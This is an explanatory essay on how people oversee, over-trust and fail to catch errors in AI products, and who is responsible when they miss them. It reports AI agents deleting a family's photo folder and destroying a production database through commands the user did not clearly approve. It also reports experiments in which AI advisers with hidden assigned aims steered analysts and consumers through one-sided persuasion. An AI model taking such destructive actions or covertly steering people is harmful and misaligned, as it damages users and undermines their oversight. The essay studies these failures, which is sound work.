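# How people use and over-trust AI products, and who is responsible when they fail to intervene

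## What overseeing an AI product involves, and the terms for its failures

Human oversight means watching an AI system, recognising its failures and acting on them. Examples include a lawyer reading a chatbot's draft before filing it, a programmer clicking "allow" when a coding tool wants to run a command, and a driver keeping an eye on a car that steers itself. Many AI products depend on these people to catch the software's mistakes. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, describes users as the last line of defence against AI failures. When a user misses a failure, someone has to decide who is responsible for the damage.

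In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. Cowork is an AI agent, meaning that it can use tools to take actions, such as moving files or running code, as well as answer questions. According to Davidov's post, which the news site dev.ua quoted, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and he gave it. The agent then deleted a folder holding fifteen years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the deletion bypassed the trash folder because it ran through the computer's command line. Apple's support staff later pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that brought the files back. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reproduces a message in which the agent wrote that its script had run a delete command on what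 it took to be a separate, empty folder. This account rests entirely on Davidov's own telling, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* marks the case as alleged.

The man agreed to delete temporary files, and the published accounts leave unclear whether any prompt covered the command that destroyed the photographs. Before blaming him, one would want to know what the prompt displayed, whether the delete command appeared on the screen before it ran and, if so, whether he could have understood it. The number of harmless requests he had already answered would also matter, since attention tends to fall as requests pile up (approval fatigue). So would what Anthropic had built to stop such a command and what it had told its customers to expect.

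Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, as it stood in October 2026, promises that the product will always ask before it permanently deletes files. It also advises users to watch for unexpected patterns, because they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". The same page tells users, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude". These last two statements are compatible only if a person can be responsible for an action that nobody expected them to check.

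The provider, the deployer and the user of an AI system could share that responsibility. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes the first two terms from the European Union's AI Act. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, and the user is the person who works with it. In a hospital, the provider is a software company, the deployer is the hospital and the user is a radiologist. In Davidov's home, the same man was both deployer and user.

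Two research fields supply most of the evidence on how well users do this work. Human-computer interaction (HCI) examines how people use software and how its design changes what they do. Human factors, the older field, developed around cockpits and control rooms and mainly studies which tasks a person can perform reliably alongside a machine. Researchers in both fields typically give people a system that sometimes makes mistakes and record what they look at, accept and override.

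### Checking, approving and monitoring

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of an AI system in a specific task. It consists of monitoring and intervening, and they say an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it. Nobody assigned or trained Davidov, but a request on his screen made him an overseer until he answered it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says agents that ask for approval while they work generally blur the line between user and overseer.

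What a person can do depends on how the oversight is arranged. Someone who checks outputs reads a finished product, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code, and corrects or rejects it. Someone who approves actions in advance grants or refuses a request while the system waits. Someone who monitors a system watches it run on its own and can stop it.

Baum and Laux distinguish approving from monitoring by what happens if the person does nothing. An approval is a "gate", because the process produces no output without the person's contribution. The power to stop is a "switch", because the process runs to its end by default and the person can only prevent or change the result. The two are adjacent on an older ten-step scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between these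 levels, because only at level 6 does the computer act when the human doesn't respond. A person who fails at a gate has clicked to approve, whereas a person who fails at a switch has done nothing. A compulsory sign-off remains a gate "however routine", so an unthinking click has the same causal role as a careful one.

A reviewer can check an AI's outputs before or after they take effect. If a report takes effect only once a reviewer releases it, the reviewer is a gate. Often the review comes later, as in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), where tutors read records of conversations between students and an AI and gave feedback on its answers. A tutor who finds a mistake this way can improve later answers, but the student has already read the wrong one.

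In the same month as the Davidov case, an engineer monitoring a coding agent caught one problem, missed the next and lost a production database. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, described moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was running Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. When he noticed the agent creating a long list of resources that should already have existed, he stopped it and found out why. While the agent was removing the duplicates, he gave it an archive from his old computer. He did not notice when it unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with an older one that listed his live course platform. The agent then said it would run Terraform's destroy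 command because that would be cleaner. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, and he let it run. The command erased the platform, two and a half years of student submissions and the automatic backups. Amazon's staff restored the database a day later.

What overseers can see also depends on their position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. Davidov's permission looks like an example of this. Deleting temporary files was a reasonable plan, but the harm came from the folder the script then named.

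Some oversight happens before the system starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Baum and Laux use a car to show why limits matter. The driver might have to confirm each lane change (a gate) and might be able to override the choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking is too fast for either, so a person can only adjust in advance how readily the brakes respond. Much of what an AI agent does in a second is closer to emergency braking in this respect.

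### The terms and where they came from

Most of the vocabulary for overseeing AI products is older than the products. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial process control. She argued that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, but then leave them the tasks that could not be automated, which are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the skill to do so, yet they have to step in when conditions are abnormal. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports the same irony in AI, where the people whose imperfections a system is supposed to overcome end up overseeing it.

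In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, disuse is relying on it too little, and abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people left working with it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, equate misuse and disuse with what researchers now call overreliance and underreliance.

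In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their co-workers studied automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. An early definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, describes people using the machine's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The researchers gave students and professional pilots simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that was usually right, and they distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a gauge drifts out of range, no alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine because the aid reports a fire that the other instruments do not show. Grigorev's acceptance of the destroy command was close to a commission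 error, and his failure to notice the swapped file, which the agent did not point out, was closer to an omission error.

Complacency is related to automation bias but measured differently. It means checking a system less when it usually works, and researchers can observe it by tracking where and how often people look, even when the system makes no mistakes. In a 2010 review of research on both, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is at the root of each. They reported both in experts as well as novices, and doubted that simple practice or instructions would eliminate them. Whether this holds for AI products is a question for newer experiments.

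Overreliance is accepting an AI output or action that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. A log showing that someone approved a bad command therefore establishes overreliance but not its cause. The person may have been complacent, short of time or unable to understand the command, and how much they are to blame depends heavily on which it was.

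### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, adopts a definition that requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

Schemmer and colleagues turned this into numbers. In their procedure the person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. They discard every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree, because agreement gives no sign of whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios remain:

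- Relative AI reliance is the number of cases in which the person switched to correct advice, divided by all cases in which the person was at first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of cases in which the person held out against wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the person was at first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose that in 20 cases a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 16 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 0.80. In another 10 cases, the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and the person keeps their answer in 4. Their relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. This person usually accepts correct advice, but gives up a correct answer more often than not when the AI contradicts it.

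Overall accuracy can hide that completely. In an invented set of 100 cases that includes those 30, the person and the AI agree on the other 70 and are right in 65 of them. Alone, the AI gets 85 cases right and the person gets 75. We can then compare three people who start from the same first answers and keep them wherever the AI agrees.

| | Switched to a correct AI | Held out against a wrong AI | Final score out of 100 |
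|---|---|---|---|
| The person above | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 85 |
| A stubborn colleague | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 10 of 10 (1.00) | 85 |
| Someone who copies the AI every time | 20 of 20 (1.00) | 0 of 10 (0.00) | 85 |

They have almost nothing in common as overseers, and the copier is not overseeing anything, but an employer looking at the last column would think they were equally good.

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is to measure what the person contributes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well people work with AI, model this in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* with the formula P = c + (1 − c)F, which psychologists first used for guessing in multiple-choice exams. P is the person's chance of success on the task, F is their chance of doing the human part correctly, and c, the "AI floor", is the success rate of someone who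 just sends back the AI's own answer. With a floor of 0.80, a person with no skill has a 0.80 chance of success, and a person with an even chance of doing the human part correctly has a 0.90 chance. By their calculation, a task then gives about a ninth as much information about the second person as it would if copying never worked.

An experiment from November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows the same masking with real participants. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people did not catch more of the AI's errors. They overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time without explanations and about 38% with them, a difference well within chance.

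Researchers can calculate Schemmer's ratios only if the user has formed a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, and a user who faces an approval prompt usually hasn't. Tests of agents therefore have to use simpler counts, such as the share of harmful commands that people refuse. That share can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of saying no unless researchers also count the safe commands refused. How often the AI is wrong during a test also matters. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, which sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, was 86% accurate, but they picked the 16 reviews so that half came with wrong advice. Participants therefore met errors far more often than ordinary users of that system would, and may well have stayed more alert as a result.

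Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. By that standard, all three people in the table fail, since none of them beats the AI's 85. They add that if an AI's errors follow no pattern anyone could detect, the best policy for performance is always to follow whichever of the two is better on average. An overseer who misses such an undetectable error has made no mistake in judgement.

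### Four kinds of responsibility

To call someone "responsible" for a failure can mean at least four things, and arguments about oversight often slide from one to another.

Causal responsibility means that a person's conduct contributed to the outcome. In Davidov's case, the causes included his request, his permission, the agent's script, and Anthropic's decisions about what the agent could do unasked. Nearly every failure has several causes, and the ones an account mentions affect who seems responsible. Fortune (2026) traced Grigorev's loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. His own account describes a series of decisions, beginning with his choice to put two projects on shared infrastructure, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

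Responsibility can also come with a role. A radiologist whose hospital assigns her to review an AI's readings neglects her duty if she skips the review, even if every reading that day is correct. Organisations have such duties too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the view that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It says that developers should build mechanisms that make agents pause for human input, and that deployers should choose the mix of approval, monitoring and later review that suits the risk.

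Legal liability concerns whom the law will punish or make pay. Someone who did nothing wrong can be liable, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness. Anthropic, as the provider, says its users remain responsible, but a court might disagree.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues report that most philosophical accounts of it share three conditions. The person's conduct must have contributed to the outcome (the causal condition), the person must have understood the situation or been able to (the epistemic condition), and the person must have had some control over their own conduct (autonomy). Sterz and colleagues apply these conditions to overseers. An overseer needs the power to make a real difference, which a broken stop button does not give, and enough knowledge of the system to see that a risk is near and what would avert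 it. Autonomy here means self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. They give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal mind would wander.

They then argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet these conditions and have the right intentions for the role. If so, a product that hides the relevant command from its user weakens both the safeguard and the case for blaming the user. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

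The words "have been able to" cause most of the difficulty. Grigorev did not know that the destroy command would reach his live database, but he could have found out by reviewing Terraform's plan by hand, and he had already had one warning that evening. He wrote that the incident was his fault. The published facts do not settle Davidov's case. If the command never appeared on his screen, nothing he could have read at that moment would have saved the photographs, and any blame would have to rest on his earlier decision to let an agent work among files he could not risk losing. Experiments can help establish how much a user in his place could have noticed by measuring how often people in a similar position do notice.

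## Experiments on people given wrong AI advice

In ordinary work it is hard to tell how an AI's mistake affected the person who accepted it, because both AI systems and people tend to go wrong on hard cases. A doctor who agrees with a machine's wrong reading might have reached the same reading alone. Researchers avoid this problem by controlling when the AI errs. They write the faulty answer in advance, or secretly instruct a real model to give it, and then randomly choose who sees it, or on which questions. If people do worse on average when they see the faulty answer, researchers can conclude that the advice caused the drop.

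The fullest version of this design compares people working alone, people with an AI that is right and people with an AI that is wrong. The harm is how much worse people do with a wrong AI than alone, and the benefit is how much better they do with a right one. Many experiments leave out the people working alone, which makes the study cheaper but means it can't separate the harm from the benefit.

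### A wrong assistant on short puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026) made all of these comparisons in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, which anyone can confirm by adding the two prices.

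Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chat assistant on the screen. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others. Participants who had the assistant consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, people working alone got a little under half of the puzzles right. Having the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered accuracy by about 15 points when its answer was wrong. People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, even after it made errors.

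Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They fit it into a theory that adds a third system, AI, which is outside the head, to the two that psychologists already distinguish, fast intuition and slow deliberation. The results don't depend on the theory, and "surrender" may be too strong a word for some of what happened. A person who has found chatbots reliable on short puzzles has some reason to trust their answers, and these participants had little reason to suspect that someone had rigged this chatbot.

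When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. That figure overstates the harm, because more than half of the unaided answers were wrong and many of the people who copied a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway. The 15-point drop in accuracy is a better measure. It means that people got roughly a third fewer answers right with a wrong assistant than they would have without one.

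In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave also tried to make participants less careful by putting them under time pressure. In the third, they tried to make participants more careful by paying for correct answers and telling them immediately whether each answer was right. Payment and feedback led people to overrule more of the assistant's errors, but its wrong advice still lowered accuracy in every condition.

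If the assistant is right with probability *a*, accuracy changes by roughly 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) percentage points on average, which is zero when *a* is 0.375. People would therefore gain from an assistant that was right only 40% of the time. One that was right 95% of the time would raise their scores by 23 points, and the same readiness to accept its answers would produce both the gain and the remaining errors. This assumes that people treat an assistant the same way whatever its record. If they grow complacent as its record improves, each remaining error does more harm.

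### Doctors and planted errors

Puzzles for online volunteers are very different from professional work, and medicine has the most experiments with professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

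Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as the usual reference works. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps. The average score was 85% for physicians given only sound recommendations and 73% for those given some with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

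That average covers all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. Nobody in the trial worked without the AI, so it compared good advice with bad and can't show how either group would have done unaided.

The trial also can't show whether AI literacy training reduces automation bias, because it had no untrained group. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, concluded from the trial that formal AI literacy training "doesn't prevent automation bias". The physicians' errors do show that they were still susceptible after 20 hours of training, but they might have been more susceptible without it.

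An older American study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023, did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. It asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure, using X-rays and other records. Clinicians were 73% accurate alone and about 3 points better with a standard AI model. The researchers also deliberately biased some models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models cut accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the biased models came with explanations, in the form of images highlighting what had influenced them, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, so clinicians who studied them had a clue that something was wrong.

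For the clinicians, the loss from a bad model was almost four times the gain from a good one, whereas with the puzzles the gain was larger. This is probably partly because the clinicians were already right most of the time, so they had less to gain and more to lose. The standard model also made mistakes, whereas Shaw and Nave's assistant was always right in its accurate condition. These differences make it unwise to quote a single number as the effect of wrong AI advice.

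Wrong advice can also mislead people who believe it came from a human. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but inaccurate advice reduced physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried. Scepticism towards AI therefore gave little protection, and some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow any confident second opinion.

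### Advice with no wrong answer

In all of these experiments the AI gives a demonstrably wrong answer. But AI can also influence choices on which competent people disagree, and much professional work consists of such choices. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, measured this influence in a randomised trial.

Fifty analysts evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or close it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour and had to make four choices to reach a recommendation.

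| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | By the change after farms enrolled, set against the change elsewhere | By their levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

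Any one of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. An analyst could therefore get an estimate above or below the board's threshold without making a mistake.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip determined which option an AI agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent's instructions, which were hidden from the analysts, were to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts guessed that the agent had an assigned preference.

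The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been 50%, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured. The main measure is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 percentage points. Assuming that nobody picked an option to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's, which brings the total to 86%.

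This measures deference rather than error, because neither option was wrong. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually needs a correct answer against which to score people. An analyst who always went along with the agent could have produced a respectable report in which a reviewer would find no mistakes, but the cooperative would not have got the independent judgement it was presumably paying for.

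Some of the deference came from analysts who had no view of their own. On 77% of the choices the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, and were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when it agreed with them. Some of these switches may have been reasonable, since the agent gave real arguments. Cornelißen reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and quotes the researchers' view that its influence came from "making the case for only one option".

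The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided whether it favoured extending or closing the service, and the effect was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance. They publicly registered their main analyses, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

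The analysts knew the statistical methods well but were new to farming, and just under a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

Expertise may help more when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science hiring test from a large American company. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated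 more.

Anthropic's trial also has a result in the AI's favour. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, the analysts were not randomly assigned to work without the agent; 11 of the 61 chose to. The percentages work out at about six analysts in 11 and three in 50, and people who turn down a coding agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or patience. Still, the gap is so large that it would be surprising if none of it came from the agent. An employer could well get sounder code and less independent judgement from the same tool.

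In the experiment, coin flips assigned the agent a side, but agents also have preferences of their own. When the researchers assigned no side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Coin flips spread analysts across both options, but if many teams use one model with the same defaults, their reports will tend to agree, and readers may mistake this for independent confirmation. IT之家 says the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus.

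### What people know about their own deference

When the analysts explained their choices after the task, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

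The analysts may not have been deceiving themselves. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason, and may see no need to say who suggested it. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was small enough that it was not absurd for them to call the recommendation their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

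Either way, people who had deferred to the AI often wrote explanations that looked like evidence of independent thought. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Similarly, after an accident, a user who explains why they approved an agent's action may in good faith give the agent's reason rather than their own, and an investigator would need the log to find out.

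People can also be content with advice that has harmed them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be best. One group had a neutral adviser, a second had one that secretly aimed to promote a worse option, and a third had one with the same hidden aim and a set of established influence tactics.

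The advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. So people noticed some difference, but most did not notice enough to reject the adviser. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called the hidden-aim adviser without the influence tactics helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral adviser.

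Outside the laboratory, Anthropic used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those with the potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a self-diagnosis without caveats. Roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average. Approval was below average where people seemed to have acted on the AI's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message it had drafted. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. The classifier could not confirm harm, and people who rate conversations are not typical users. Still, the pattern suggests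 that users' ratings are informative only once a mistake has visible consequences.

### When people reject good advice

Overreliance is only one reason a person and an AI can perform badly together. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

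The losses were concentrated in decisions, such as classifying images or forecasting demand. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of a gain, though few of the experiments covered them. People working with the AI did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

If a person working with an AI scores lower than the AI alone on questions with right and wrong answers, the person must have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This is at least partly underreliance. The experiments predate the current generation of models, and AI systems have since improved at many of these tasks. If the pattern holds, human intervention would lower accuracy in a larger share of today's pairings. The average result cannot settle whether a particular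 job needs a human check, because these experiments mainly measured accuracy, and a check may exist to catch one rare but very serious error.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

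In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Distrust explains only part of why physicians with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, because the researchers gave the model the full case with a carefully written prompt, and a physician who typed in a short question would have received a poorer answer.

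These results look hard to reconcile with Qazi's physicians, who went along with planted errors. The difference may depend on whether people learn about the AI's mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In most experiments with planted errors, participants never find out that the AI was wrong, so they don't have this reason to trust it less. Shaw and Nave's third experiment fits this account, since people overruled more errors when they received feedback, although payment may also have contributed. The account doesn't explain the radiologists, who knew no more about the AI's errors and still discounted its advice. They may have been more attached to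 their own judgement because they make such judgements every day.

People can also fail to benefit from an AI by not using it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned general practices in the United Kingdom to receive a stethoscope with AI that detects heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. About 70% of the practices that received it stopped using it or used it very little, and the trial found no significant benefit across the whole population of patients. Patients whose doctors did use it were nearly twice as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. That comparison is not random, because doctors decided whom to examine and probably chose patients they already suspected of having a problem.

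### From the laboratory to a job

No patients were at risk in the diagnostic experiments, and no farms depended on the analysts' report. People might check more carefully when a mistake could injure someone or end a career, but they might also have less chance to. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors wrote that errors from automation bias are "likely to be further compounded by the usual time pressures" on clinicians. Shaw and Nave's payments suggest that incentives reduce the problem without removing it, but a small bonus for solving a puzzle is a poor guide to how doctors behave when their medical licence is at stake.

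Participants also had little practice with the system they used. The analysts had an hour with their agent and the physicians had six cases. Someone who uses a tool every day for a year might learn where it tends to fail, or might stop checking its output after months without a problem. Both seem likely, depending on the person and the kind of error, and a short experiment can't show which is more common.

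The experiments also mostly leave out professional duty. Participants were there to solve a puzzle or write a report with an AI's help. No organisation had appointed them to oversee the AI, told them what kinds of failure to expect or set aside time for them to check its work. A radiologist who must sign each reading has a duty to check it that Shaw and Nave's participants did not have, and may approach the AI's answer differently.

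How often people miss an error also doesn't establish whether a particular person could have caught it. When four in five people accept a wrong answer to a puzzle like the one about the prices of a bat and a ball, the mistake is common but easy to avoid, because nearly everyone can check the answer by adding the two prices. Catching an error in a diagnosis may take knowledge that the person lacks. Two experiments could therefore find the same rate of acceptance but give different grounds for blame.

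These experiments may differ from real use most in how often the AI is wrong. Qazi's flawed recommendations covered half of the cases, as wrong advice did in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review test. An experiment with one error in a thousand answers would need an enormous number of participants. Research on visual search suggests that such frequent errors may make people more attentive. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find target objects in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener does. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A person overseeing a reliable AI is looking for errors that are that rare or rarer. The number of errors that person misses depends on how often the AI fails as well as how often people notice, and researchers who plant the errors set the failure rate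 in advance.

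## Product records and tests of people approving an AI agent's actions

Companies that sell AI agents have records of ordinary work, in which dangerous actions occur at their real-world rate and users have their own files at stake. But nobody planted the errors in these records, so their total number is unknown. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. It has counted how often users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve the agent's requests, and it has paid for a test of how often people catch a dangerous request.

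### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent can read files, edit them, or send commands to the shell, the text interface through which a computer runs programs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. The software displays the agent's proposed action and waits for the user to allow it, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about actions of that kind.

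Users can also change their settings so that the agent asks for approval less often. An allow-rule lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt, and "bypass permissions" mode switches the prompts off. Some allow-rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that permits any command starting with "python" permits any Python script, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

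OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted area of the computer called a sandbox and may have to ask for approval before acting outside it. Users can approve such a request once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

Approval prompts often tell the user little about the action they are approving. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks like a routine installation, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

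A company's log can record the command, the user's answer, the settings in force and the number of earlier prompts in the session, but not whether the user read or understood the command.

### Why 97% approval proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic took the approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts "reflexively", although it accepted that most of the commands were probably safe.

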